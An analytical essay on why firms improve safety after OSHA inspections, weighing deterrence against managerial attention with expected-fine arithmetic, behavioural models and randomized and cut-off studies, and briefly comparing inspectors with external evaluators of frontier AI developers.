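# How regulatory inspection changes corporate safety behaviour: attention and deterrence

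## What a safety inspection does and why firms might respond

Inspection is one of the main ways governments try to keep workplaces, mines, hospitals and banks safe. In an inspection, a public authority examines a firm's premises, records or systems and can order corrections or impose penalties. This differs from an audit, in which a party independent of the work examines it against stated criteria. Auditors are often private, and the firm they examine often pays them. Researchers who have followed firms after inspections, mostly in workplace safety, have often found that injuries fell, though the size of the drop varies a good deal between studies and some studies find no drop.

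The drop is puzzling because so little money is at stake. In the United States, where much of the research comes from, the average workplace can expect a federal safety inspection less than once a century, and the average fine for a serious violation is below $5,000. A firm that cared only about fines would have little reason to change anything. Either inspections raise the cost of breaking rules by more than these figures suggest, or they influence firms in some other way, perhaps by making managers look at hazards they had stopped noticing. The answer affects whether a regulator should spend its budget on heavier penalties or on more visits.

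### One inspection, from selection to follow-up

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces under a 1970 statute, and some states run their own programmes under its supervision. A metal-stamping plant with 60 employees might have one press that is missing its guard.

An OSHA fact sheet ranks the reasons an inspector might visit the plant. Imminent danger comes first, followed by severe injuries and deaths, complaints from workers, referrals from other agencies or the press, planned visits to dangerous industries or sites with high injury rates, and checks on earlier violations. Employers must report a death within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24. If a complaint concerns a lesser hazard and the worker who made it agrees, OSHA can telephone the employer instead of visiting. The employer then has five working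 days to reply in writing with the problems found and the corrections made or planned.

Before a visit, the inspector reads up on the plant's history and the rules most likely to apply there. Inspectors normally arrive without notice, though the employer can insist on a warrant. After showing credentials, the inspector explains why OSHA chose the plant, walks through it with a manager and a workers' representative if there is one, interviews some employees in private and reads the injury records. The inspector may point out the unguarded press, and the manager may have a guard fitted the same afternoon. The law still requires a citation, a formal finding that the firm broke a named rule, usually with an order to correct it. But the quick repair counts as good faith, which can lower the fine.

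The inspector reports the findings to an area director, who decides whether a violation exists and issues the citation with a deadline for correction and a proposed penalty, according to OSHA's booklet for employers (2024). The plant must post the citation at or near the press, where employees can see it, for three working days or until someone fixes the hazard, whichever is longer. It has 15 working days to contest the finding, the deadline or the amount. Many employers negotiate instead. In fiscal 2015, according to the trade magazine ISHN, 65% of inspections with a citation ended in an informal or expedited settlement, and an informal settlement cut the penalty by about 41% on average. Those figures are old, but they show that a firm may pay less than OSHA proposes. An employer who contests in good faith does not have to correct the contested item until an independent commission rules,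 so a dispute can leave the press unguarded for longer.

If the plant accepts the citation, it pays the penalty, fits the guard and sends OSHA a letter, signed by a member of management, certifying the fix. OSHA requires more detailed proof for a serious violation. A second inspector may come to check. If the press still has no guard, the plant faces a separate penalty for failure to correct the hazard, currently up to $16,550 a day. OSHA's penalty memo (2025) generally limits this to 30 days, for a maximum total of nearly $500,000. If the plant fits the guard but takes it off again within five years of an earlier citation that has become final, OSHA can treat the lapse as a repeated violation, which carries a maximum penalty of $165,514.

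Those later penalties give the firm a much stronger financial reason to fix a cited hazard than the first fine alone would, even though OSHA makes follow-up visits only in certain circumstances. Before the visit, the firm is unlikely to be fined for the press. Afterwards, OSHA knows about the press, and a manager has to sign a statement that it has been repaired, knowing that false statements are punishable. Small fines are a weaker explanation for why a firm would make improvements that no citation required, or improve when the inspector cited nothing.

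### How often inspectors come, and what a violation costs

In fiscal 2025 OSHA carried out 30,273 federal inspections, down from 34,625 the year before. It planned 13,962 of them, mostly under programmes aimed at known hazards such as falls, heat and silica dust. The other 16,311 were responses to events, including 6,664 to complaints, 6,079 to referrals, and 909 to deaths or catastrophes.

OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* gives more than 8 million worksites and about 1,850 inspectors, counting state programmes in both figures. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* summarises a 2026 report by the AFL-CIO, the US union federation, which estimates that federal OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace in its charge once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991. Dividing all 8 million worksites by the number of federal inspections gives 264 years,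 but this overstates the interval because state inspectors cover many of those sites. The AFL-CIO counts 618 federal inspectors and 1,033 state ones, fewer in total than OSHA does, probably in part because OSHA's page uses older numbers. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) reports that the agency lost more than 180 inspectors between September 2024 and September 2025. The agency's head now wants to fill 180 vacancies.

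The union's interval gives a rough idea of the expected penalty, which is the probability that the authority catches and penalises a firm multiplied by the size of the penalty. One visit in 191 years is a chance of about 0.5% a year. The average federal penalty for a serious violation in fiscal 2025 was $4,678, according to the AFL-CIO's report. If a visiting inspector were certain to spot the unguarded press, the expected penalty would be about $24 a year, or about $87 at the legal maximum for a serious violation. Either sum is probably less than the cost of fitting the guard. Even in cases where a worker died, the median federal penalty was only $16,550, the same as the maximum for a single serious violation.

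The average interval does not apply to many firms, however, because OSHA does not choose workplaces at random. A plant that reports an amputation immediately becomes a high priority. Among sites with no recent accident, OSHA targets its planned visits. OSHA's *US Department of Labor updates inspection program* (2025) describes the main scheme outside construction, which selects establishments with 20 or more employees whose reported injury rates are high or rising. At the 2025 pace, an interval of 191 years implies about 5.8 million workplaces under federal inspectors. If, hypothetically, every planned inspection went to the most dangerous 5% of them, each of those sites would be inspected about once in 21 years, not counting visits prompted by complaints or accidents. The expected penalty for the press would then be around $220 a year, which is still small but nine times the figure for the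 average site.

Targeting is less orderly in practice. The scheme for high-rate sites produced only 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, according to the National Law Review, although those inspections found violations at a higher rate than other planned inspections outside construction. The scheme also depends on employers to report their own injuries. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) describes an audit by the Labor Department's inspector general that found an average of 59% of establishments failed to file required yearly reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA could not tell which establishments had to file, so it could not effectively cite those that failed to.

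A clause in OSHA's annual funding law bars many inspections of small employers in low-risk industries. The inspector general suspected that nearly 500 inspections over 14 months had breached it. OSHA reviewed 27 of the files and found that four met none of the permitted exceptions. It attributed the other 23 to coding errors. Because of the clause, a small employer in a low-risk industry may have almost no chance of a planned inspection, while a large warehouse with a bad safety record may reasonably expect one. A study that applies the national average inspection rate to both will misjudge how likely each was to be inspected.

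### Two accounts of the response

On the deterrence account, firms improve safety because inspection raises the expected cost of violations, which includes fines, liability to injured workers and lost reputation. An inspection can raise this cost without any change in the law. A manager who had assumed that inspectors never came now knows that they do, and the next offence of the same kind may count as repeated, with a maximum fine ten times higher. Researchers call the effect on the inspected or penalised firm "specific deterrence", and the effect on other firms that know enforcement exists, such as a rival whose owner hears about the fine, "general deterrence". However, many studies use "specific deterrence" for any change in an inspected firm's later conduct, whatever caused it, so the effects they report are not necessarily evidence of deterrence.

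The attention account holds that firms leave hazards unfixed because managers can keep only so much in mind. Managers have to deal with orders, staffing and breakdowns every day, but they can put off replacing a missing guard on a press until somebody is hurt. A manager may know about the guard, disapprove and still not get round to replacing it for years. An inspection makes someone attend to safety. That person has to walk the floor with the inspector, sit through the closing meeting, read the posted citation and sign the letter to OSHA, and may also notice a blocked exit or a frayed cable along the way. On this view, the firm would have gained from fixing these hazards all along, because injuries are expensive, and the fine matters little except perhaps in making the inspector's findings hard to ignore.

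Both accounts can be true of the same firm, and each has formal versions that yield different predictions. People often assume one account without saying so. The AFL-CIO, for instance, concludes from its figures that OSHA has too few resources to be a deterrent. That may well be right, but it does not follow that the inspections OSHA does make achieve little.

### Three explanations that resemble them

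Some of the improvement after an inspection may simply be forced correction. If an inspector cites an unguarded press, the law requires the plant to guard it, and injuries at that press stop. This can happen without anyone revising an estimate of future fines or thinking harder about safety in general. In injury statistics, the result looks the same as if the inspection had deterred the firm or reminded it about safety. The location of the improvement helps distinguish these explanations, because if correction orders explain all of it, injuries should fall only where the cited hazards were. Forced correction also relies on a threat, since the plant faces daily penalties if it doesn't comply, but that threat concerns one known hazard and need not make the firm more careful elsewhere.

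Firms may also learn something from an inspection. OSHA's booklet describes its inspectors as trained professionals who can help employers recognise hazards and suggest ways of correcting them, and a small firm with no safety specialist may get its first competent advice that way. Learning is easy to confuse with attention, since in both cases the manager sees a hazard that went unseen before the visit. A manager who had never heard that cutting engineered stone releases dangerous silica dust learns from the visit, while one who knew it and had let the ventilation lapse is only reminded. If learning were the full explanation, a purely advisory visit should work as well as an inspection, and a second inspection covering the same ground should add very little.

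A sense of legal duty is the hardest of the three to isolate. Many managers think a firm should obey the law whatever the odds of a fine, so they comply once they learn from a citation that theirs has broken it. An observer may credit the penalty for a firm's response to an enforcement action when a citation with no fine might have had the same effect. Duty also differs from attention because it should lead managers to fix what the rules cover, but give them no particular reason to deal with hazards that no rule mentions.

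### Who examines AI developers

Outside organisations also examine frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but most of them lack an inspector's powers. Public institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with the developers. So do non-profit evaluators, including METR, which studies what AI systems can do and how they behave, and SecureBio, which looks at biological risks. Commercial firms have begun to join them, and the consultancy Accenture is to place evaluators inside the developer Anthropic with access close to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a field in which the developers hold most of the bargaining power. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a new model and got four, although according to a voluntary standard in the field,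 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An OSHA inspector can arrive unannounced, seek a warrant if the employer refuses entry, and start the process that leads to a citation with a deadline and a fine. These external evaluators can do none of this. They can report what they find and, where their agreement permits, publish it, but the developer decides what to do next. If their work makes developers safer, it has to do so through attention, learning or concern for reputation.

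## What deterrence and attention each predict

The deterrence account comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. In this theory, offenders want much the same things as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant it to cover tax evasion and traffic offences as well as robbery, and it extends easily to a factory that leaves a press unguarded.

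In its simplest form, a firm complies when

C < p × F

where C is the yearly cost of complying, p is the probability of a penalty in that year and F is the size of the penalty. Becker counted F as the monetary equivalent of everything the offender suffers, so for a firm it can include lawsuits and lost customers as well as the fine. A calculation that uses only the fine therefore understates the threat, and nobody knows by how much.

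Firms also choose how much to spend on safety overall, and penalties should raise that amount a little. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (Gray and Scholz, 1989) describes a firm that minimises the sum of its accident costs, expected penalties and safety spending. Without penalties, the firm would keep spending until the last dollar saved exactly a dollar in accident costs. If that dollar also cuts expected penalties by 2 cents, the firm keeps spending until the last dollar saves only 98 cents in accident costs.

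### The expected fine in 1975 and today

Critics have long used this kind of arithmetic to argue that OSHA cannot make much difference. Bartel and Thomas (1982), in *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries*, report that in 1975 the average fine was $26 per violation and there were 0.02 inspections per firm. The expected fine was therefore 52 cents, too little to make any firm buy a press guard.

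Bartel and Thomas quoted the headline figure to question it. Most of the country's five million workplaces were small shops and service businesses with little need of safety inspection, and OSHA concentrated on larger and more dangerous sites. It inspected about 30% of the manufacturing plants in their sample each year, and it inspected General Motors 614 times between 1972 and 1975. The average fine was low because most violations were minor and drew fines of about $3 each. Fines averaged $450 for serious or repeat violations and $5,400 for wilful ones. If a plant has a 30% chance of inspection and the inspector is certain to find the problem, the expected fine for a serious violation is $135, about 260 times the headline figure.

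These numbers are not quite consistent, probably because they come from different years. Bartel and Thomas put the share of minor violations at about 70%, but if the other 30% cost at least $450 each, the overall average would be at least $137, not $26. On either figure, a large manufacturer faced a much bigger threat than the average workplace did.

Worksites now average about 0.004 inspections a year and the average fine is about $5,000, so the expected fine is $20 a year. The AFL-CIO's numbers give a similar figure of $24. The inspection rate counts worksites that state inspectors cover, so it is slightly too low for the rest. The average fine comes from *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025), where the 90th percentile is only around $15,000. The $5,000 seems to be the total for an inspection, since it matches Watson's average of about $100 per worker at plants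 with about 50 workers. The 1975 fine was for a single violation, so the rise in the expected fine from 52 cents to $20 overstates how much the threat has grown, even before allowing for inflation.

Today's average also combines very different firms and hazards. OSHA still targets its visits, and large plants have often had far more of them than average. OSHA inspected about 26% of the manufacturers in Gray and Scholz's sample in a given year, compared with 2.3% of all plants under its authority in 1980. The manufacturers in the sample had an average of 523 workers in 1979. Fines also vary by hazard. Watson calculates an average of $12 per worker for violations of the lead rules and $6,500 per worker for violations of the rules on methylene chloride, a solvent common in construction.

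A serious injury can prompt an inspection, so much of a firm's expected fine comes from inspections that follow injuries. The fine adds to the cost of the injury, which the firm already had reason to avoid, and a manager who thinks an accident will never happen is likely to ignore both.

### Why Becker's theory favours large, rare fines

Suppose a guard costs the plant $100 a year, with the purchase price spread over the guard's life and ignoring for now any savings from fewer injuries. An expected fine of $20 a year is too small to make the plant fit the guard. The government could raise the expected fine to $100 by increasing the fine itself from $5,000 to $25,000, or by inspecting each site once in 50 years instead of once in 250. If the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, either policy gives it the same reason to comply.

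Increasing inspections costs the public much more than increasing fines, because five times as many inspections need roughly five times as many inspectors, while a fine mostly moves money from the firm to the government. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least when the probability of punishment is very small and the fine is large enough to compensate. If offenders dislike risk, the case for rare, heavy fines is stronger, because a 1% chance of losing $20,000 worries a cautious owner more than a 4% chance of losing $5,000.

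Becker noted that people with experience of the courts tended to believe that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this can be true only if offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range. That seems an odd assumption about the manager of a stamping plant. If firms do respond more to frequent inspections than to heavy fines, either they like risk or the theory is incomplete.

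Gray and Scholz point out that, under deterrence theory, an inspection should not change the view of a firm with accurate expectations, because it already knows roughly how often inspectors visit firms like its own. The firm should correct the cited violations because it has to, and otherwise carry on as before. Any wider improvement means that the firm had misjudged the risk, or that the inspection affected it in a way that has little to do with expected fines.

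### Firms that deal with one problem at a time

The attention account starts from the work of Herbert Simon, who argued that people cannot compare all their options in the way economists had supposed, because information is costly and the consequences of many decisions are unknowable. He called human rationality "bounded" and said that people "satisfice", meaning they settle for an option that is good enough (*Herbert Alexander Simon*, The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics). If the plant is running acceptably, a satisficing manager leaves a press as it is, without weighing the price of a guard against the injuries it would prevent.

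Richard Cyert and James March applied this thinking to companies in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. As Gray and Scholz summarise it, a firm has conflicting goals, such as output, cost and safety, and pursues them in turn instead of balancing them together. It reacts to recent results more than it plans. It looks for solutions when a particular problem comes up, and it slowly changes its targets and habits of attention as conditions change.

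The economist Roy Radner worked out a mathematical version in 1975, which Gray and Scholz also draw on. Managers in his model "put out fires" by working on whichever area has fallen furthest below expectations. Radner showed that this is an effective way for a firm to survive, if one exists, and that it tends to keep performance in different areas from drifting far apart. A hazard such as a missing guard can therefore go neglected under a sensible routine, because it never becomes the most urgent problem of the week.

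Gray and Scholz used this to predict how firms respond to their own accident records. An unusually bad year should make managers concentrate on safety, and accidents should then fall until another problem takes over. After an unusually good year, managers should pay less attention to safety and accidents should rise. Standard economic theory gives a firm little reason to respond to one year's luck, because its safety spending should depend on how many accidents another dollar would prevent. On the behavioural view, an inspection has an effect similar to that of a bad year, because it leads managers to give safety higher priority even when nobody has been hurt.

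Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, describes in more detail how a problem gets onto that list. His definition of attention covers noticing and interpreting an issue as well as spending time and effort on it. Decision-makers can deal with only a few issues at once, and Ocasio argues that the ones they choose depend more on their situation than on their character. For instance, a committee that meets inside a factory is likely to talk about production, while managers often go off-site when they want new ideas. The firm's rules and structure determine who attends which meeting, with what agenda and for how long.

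Ocasio cites field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in a clean place than in a dirty one. They littered even less when a single piece of litter was lying in the clean place, and also less after watching someone else drop litter there. Imitation cannot explain the last two results. Ocasio interprets them as showing that one visible breach reminded people of a rule they already accepted. A citation posted beside a press might work similarly, though behaviour in a car park is only indirect evidence about behaviour in a factory.

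Two further predictions seem to follow from Ocasio's theory, although he was not writing about inspectors. First, an inspection should achieve more if its findings reach someone with the authority to spend money, so a report that only the safety officer reads may change little. Second, because attention to one issue makes people less likely to notice and act on others, a long list of citations could draw managers' effort away from hazards the inspector never mentioned. But an inspection that makes managers think about safety in general should help with those hazards, so the attention account is less clear about them than it first looks.

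### A model with both accounts in it

Watson's model covers both firms that calculate correctly and firms that do not. A plant faces a set of hazards. Correcting one costs C and brings the plant a private benefit B, mainly from lower absence and fewer compensation claims. An inspector arrives with probability p, makes the plant correct every remaining hazard and fines it F for each one. Watson measures C, B and F per worker, but the same logic applies to a whole plant.

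If the plant corrects the hazard now, it gets B − C. If it waits, an inspector may come, in which case the plant gets B − C − F, since it has to make the correction and pay the fine as well. If no inspector comes, it gets nothing and pays nothing. A fully informed plant therefore corrects the hazard when

B − C ≥ p(B − C − F)

which simplifies to

B − C ≥ −pF/(1 − p)

Any correction with a benefit at least as large as its cost passes this test, even if fines are zero. A correction that loses money passes only if the loss is small enough compared with the threat. Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest fine that will persuade an informed plant to make such a correction:

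F ≥ (1 − p)(C − B)/p

The formula printed in Watson's paper multiplies C − B by p/(1 − p) instead of (1 − p)/p. This appears to be a slip, because it contradicts the inequality it should follow from. Suppose that a press guard costs $500 a year and saves $400 in injury costs, a net loss of $100. With p at 0.004, the corrected formula gives a minimum fine of $24,900, while the printed one gives 40 cents. A 0.4% chance of a 40-cent fine would not persuade a firm to accept a $100 loss. Watson's broader conclusion still holds, since in both versions the required fine rises with the cost of correcting the hazard and falls with the benefit.

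The minimum fine drops quickly as inspections become more common. For the same guard, it is $2,000 at a site that expects a visit once in 21 years and $233 at a 30% inspection rate. Becker's rule would require $333 at the 30% rate. Watson's figure is lower because a plant that waits in his model may have to buy the guard anyway, so waiting saves it less. At the inspection rates most workplaces face, the two rules give almost the same fine.

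The threat of a first fine can probably achieve little at an average site. With p at 0.004, an informed plant would accept a net loss of up to about $66 a year on a correction to avoid the legal maximum fine of $16,550 for a serious violation, and up to about $20 a year to avoid the average fine of $5,000.

Watson then allows the plant to be wrong about any of these quantities. Suppose the guard really saves $700 a year but the manager believes it saves $400. The manager expects the guard to lose the plant $100, when it would actually gain $200, so the press stays unguarded. If an inspector orders the plant to install the guard, the plant becomes more profitable, apart from the fine. The model covers a single period, but if the gain recurred every year, the plant would recover a $1,000 fine in five years and a $5,000 fine in 25. A firm with mistaken beliefs could therefore do better after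 being penalised if the fine is small, which cannot happen if the firm is fully informed.

Lead and methylene chloride illustrate the difference. Protecting workers from lead usually requires little more than laundering their clothes between wears, and it prevents illnesses that cost the employer money. Methylene chloride requires respirators and air filtration at roughly $4,000 to $9,000 per unit, plus monitoring and medical checks, and OSHA expected full compliance nationwide to save 34 lives a year. Complying with an order on lead might therefore pay for itself, which is probably not true for methylene chloride. Watson expects regulators to set low fines where correction is nearly profitable and high fines where it is expensive. The paper's estimates suggest that plants with low fines did better afterwards than those with high ones.

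In the model, neglect is a false belief. This fits only part of the attention account, because a manager can know that a guard would pay for itself and still not get round to ordering it. Watson mentions managerial inertia as a possible source of the mistakes but leaves open how they arise. Profits could rise after an inspection whether it corrected a false belief or prompted a manager to act on what he already knew. A rise would therefore be evidence against the fully informed firm, but it would not distinguish learning from attention.

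### Where the two accounts overlap

A firm that misjudges its chance of inspection can look much like one that has stopped paying attention. Suppose a manager believes the chance of a visit is 0.4% a year and raises the estimate to 2% after an inspection. With a $5,000 fine, the largest net loss worth accepting to correct a hazard rises from $20 to $102. The manager now fits the $100 guard, and perhaps makes several other corrections that no citation required. This is deterrence working through a revised estimate, and Gray and Scholz accept that it would produce an effect similar to the one they attribute to attention.

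Deterrence and attention predict different responses to hazards that no rule covers. A higher estimate of future fines gives managers no reason to fix these hazards, although fear of a lawsuit might, whereas an inspection that draws their attention to safety could lead them to fix these too. Managers at a plant inspected every year should already know how often inspectors come, so another visit should do little to change their estimate of future fines. It could still remind them about safety if they had become distracted.

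Comparing fined firms with unfined ones may not separate the two accounts, because a fine may itself attract attention. Gray and Scholz assume that inspections with penalties are what make firms focus on safety. If so, both accounts predict that fined firms will improve more than unfined ones. The size of the fine is a more informative test. If fines work mainly by getting managers' attention, most of the effect should come from being fined at all, whereas firms that respond to expected cost should react more to larger fines. Even this test is uncertain, since a very large fine is also hard to ignore. Gray and Scholz leave open whether managers know more about how many similar firms are penalised or about a few exceptionally large penalties.

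How long an improvement lasts may not show whether attention or deterrence caused it, because either effect can fade. Managers may turn to other problems after a year or two, or they may have expected more inspections and relax when none come. Duration may also depend more on the kind of correction than on the reason for it. A guard bolted to a press keeps protecting people whatever managers are thinking about, while extra training or supervision can lapse quickly.

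The two accounts are also compatible in principle. *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries* (Scholz and Gray, 1990) added behavioural assumptions to the usual expected-utility model instead of discarding it. The predictions below are for the pure form of each account, in which the firm either calculates accurately (deterrence) or is distracted (attention).

| Question | Deterrence account | Attention account | Where they coincide |
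|---|---|---|---|
| Does fine size or inspection frequency matter more? | For a risk-neutral firm, only the product of the two matters. A cautious firm responds more to size. | Frequency usually matters more, because each visit is a reminder. | Managers may notice very large fines most. A firm that likes risk would also respond more to frequency. |
| What happens to hazards the inspector did not cite? | No change if the firm already judged the risk correctly. | Managers correct some of them, including hazards no rule covers, unless the citations take up all their effort. | A firm that now expects more inspections also corrects uncited violations of the rules. |
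| Do firms that had no inspection respond? | Yes, if they learn that the probability or size of penalties has risen. | Little or not at all, unless news of enforcement reaches their managers. | Publicity can raise a firm's estimate of the risk and remind it of the hazard. |
| Does the improvement fade? | Not while the expected penalty stays the same. | Yes, as managers turn to other problems. | Physical changes last in either case. A raised estimate of the risk can also fade if no inspector returns. |
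| Do the corrections pay for themselves? | No. A fully informed firm has already made the profitable ones. | Often, because the firm had neglected corrections worth making. | A large fine can outweigh the gain from a profitable correction. |

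## Experiments and cut-off rules that decide who is inspected

Researchers need to know that an inspection caused an improvement before they ask whether deterrence or attention explains it. Comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones usually gives the wrong answer, because inspectors are more likely to visit dangerous sites. If they visit a stamping plant where a worker has just lost a finger but not the safer warehouse next door, the plant will probably have more injuries than the warehouse both before and after the visit, so the inspection can look useless or even harmful.

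Following the same plant over time creates the opposite error, because injury rates usually drop soon after a spike, whether or not an inspector comes. Levine (2012) explained this in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a US House subcommittee. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) followed workplaces with exceptionally high rates of serious cases (injuries and illnesses that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer). Over four years the average rate fell from 19.1 to 9.5 per 100 workers, although OSHA made planned inspections at only 30% of these workplaces. Even if each inspection prevented two cases per 100 workers, inspections would account for only about 0.6 of the 9.6-case fall. The rest was mostly a return to normal after a bad year, along with a general decline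 in injuries.

Inspectors also affect the injury records that researchers rely on. They often find that a firm has left injuries out of its log and order it to keep a more complete one, which makes the plant look more dangerous afterwards. Levine noted that in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

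Some early researchers tried to get round these problems by comparing plants that OSHA inspected early in a year with plants it inspected late, since the first group had longer to improve. They found almost no effect. However, the plants inspected early tended to have more accidents to begin with, so this comparison was biased too.

Choosing plants by lottery solves most of the problem of separating the effect of an inspection from other causes. If chance decides which similar plants are inspected, bad years, industry trends and local conditions should affect the inspected and uninspected groups equally, and any later difference in injuries comes from the inspections. A strict cut-off works in much the same way. If OSHA targets plants with at least 15 serious cases per 100 workers, a plant with 15.1 is hardly different from one with 14.9, except that it is much more likely to be inspected.

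### California's lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), writing in *Science*, compared 409 of them with 409 eligible workplaces that Cal/OSHA did not pick. All belonged to single-site firms with at least ten employees. They matched each inspected workplace with the one closest to it in number of employees among those available in the same industry and region. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' logs, because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to change how it records claims.

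Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the controls, and the cost of compensation fell by 26%. With so few firms, both figures are uncertain. The published confidence intervals, which appear to be in logarithms, convert to about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. Levine told the subcommittee there was evidence that the declines lasted at least five years, the longest period the authors studied.

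The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, which was 2.7% higher at inspected firms than at controls. The interval, from −0.5% to 5.8%, makes a large loss of jobs unlikely. The evidence on sales is weaker because the interval is wider, from −8.4% to 8.8%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the controls had gone out of business, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

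Compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26% cut would save a firm and its insurer about $6,600 a year. Levine multiplied this several times to allow for indirect costs such as lost production, but the multiplier comes from an insurer's survey of executives. Even $6,600 is far more than the $20 or so that an average workplace can expect to pay in fines each year. If the corrections cost less than they saved, these firms had been neglecting changes that would have paid for themselves, as the attention account predicts. But Levine and his co-authors had no direct measure of what firms spent on corrections. They inferred from the firms' survival, sales and credit ratings that the burden was small.

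Levine's testimony gives one average for all inspected firms, with no separate result for those that paid a fine. Splitting the firms this way would also lose much of the benefit of choosing them for inspection by lottery, because fines depended partly on the hazards at each plant.

The study was not quite the clinical trial that Levine described, because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names. They had to build a control group from uninspected firms, which might include some that Cal/OSHA picked but inspectors skipped. A Department of Labor review rated the evidence "moderate" for this reason. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, so any bias from including skipped firms is probably modest.

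### Federal lotteries

From 1987 to 1997, federal OSHA randomly selected plants to inspect in twenty high-risk manufacturing industries, leaving out the smallest plants and those it had recently inspected. Lee and Taylor used these inspections to study deaths at 65,700 plants in *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job* (working paper 2017, published in a journal in 2019). Inspections reduced the risk of a fatal accident by about 50%, and the reduction lasted to the end of the study period.

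Halving the risk of death is a much bigger effect than the 9.4% fall in injuries in California. About 28 workers in every 100,000 died each year in the industries OSHA targeted, so a plant with 100 workers could expect a death about once in 36 years. The estimate therefore depends on a small minority of plants. Inspectors may well concentrate on hazards that can kill, which would make a larger effect on deaths plausible, but this is still a surprisingly strong result for one visit.

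Lee and Taylor also found that production workers' wages fell by 2% to 3% after an inspection. They interpret this as workers accepting lower pay for safer work, which would be some independent evidence that the plants had become safer. But firms may instead have passed the cost of the corrections on to workers.

After the California study, the same researchers planned a much larger federal one. AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary of the plan from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a sample of about 29,000 establishments and a cost of about $153,000. The study was cheap because OSHA had already assigned some inspections at random. From 1999 to 2014, its Site-Specific Targeting programme listed workplaces whose injury rates two years earlier had been especially high. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on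 its list, software picked a random subset.

The researchers completed the study but found a smaller effect than they had in California. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, an account by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports that in the final sample of 13,251 establishments, being picked for inspection reduced injuries involving days away from work by 3% over about four years. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect, so the foundation called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

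The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Much of the gap between 3% and 9% arises because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Four years after OSHA drew up a list, 22% of the workplaces it had picked had no recorded inspection under the programme, while 28% of those it had not picked did have one. In the online appendix, Johnson and colleagues estimate the effect of being picked at about 3.5%. The effect of being inspected must be larger, because being picked raised the share of workplaces inspected by only about 50 percentage points, averaged over the five years. Dividing 3.5% by 0.5 gives a rough estimate of 7%, which closes most of the gap.

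*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the same authors, cites the 9% and California's 9.4% as evidence that the benefit is not confined to one state. But the California figure covers all compensation claims and does not adjust for controls that were later inspected, while the federal figure covers only serious injuries and does make that adjustment. The federal result most comparable to California's is probably Arnold Ventures' estimate of 4% for workplaces that inspectors actually reached. This is within California's range of 2% to 16%, so the studies do not contradict each other, but the federal one suggests that the true average effect is towards the lower end.

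Inspections may still be good value. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the published paper's estimate that each inspection brings a social benefit of about $125,000, roughly 35 times what it costs OSHA. That is close to 2.4 injuries at about $53,500 each, the paper's assumed cost of a serious injury, so the estimate does not seem to subtract what employers spent on corrections.

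The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) combined a randomised trial with a cut-off comparison, and neither produced a statistically significant effect. For workplaces on OSHA's highest-priority list, every estimate pointed towards fewer injuries after an inspection, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out no effect. Li and Singleton point out that the evaluation used injury data collected only in 2007. When they limited their own sample to that year, they also found little effect.

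### OSHA's injury-rate cut-off

Li and Singleton used the rule that decided which workplaces went on OSHA's highest-priority inspection list. For example, OSHA used injury data for 2002 to plan its inspections from April 2004 to August 2005, and put workplaces with 15 or more serious cases per 100 workers on the list. They then compared 2006 injuries at workplaces just above and just below the cut-off. They did the same for other years, each with its own cut-off.

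Crossing the line made an inspection more likely but not certain, so they divided one jump by another:

effect of an inspection = change in injury rate at the cut-off ÷ change in inspection probability at the cut-off

The probability of a planned inspection rose by 22.7 percentage points at the cut-off. The rate of serious cases in the following year was about 0.4 per 100 workers lower just above the cut-off than just below it. Dividing 0.4 by 0.227 gives a reduction of about 1.8 cases per 100 workers for each inspection, or roughly 20% of the usual rate near the cut-off.

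The figure of 1.8 comes from the 2017 draft. In the abstract of the published article, Li and Singleton (2019) report the same pattern but do not give the size of the effect. Serious cases fell in the calendar year after the inspection cycle, but they found no effect in later years or on other measures of injury, including the total number of cases. Inspections may therefore have made some injuries less severe without preventing them, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

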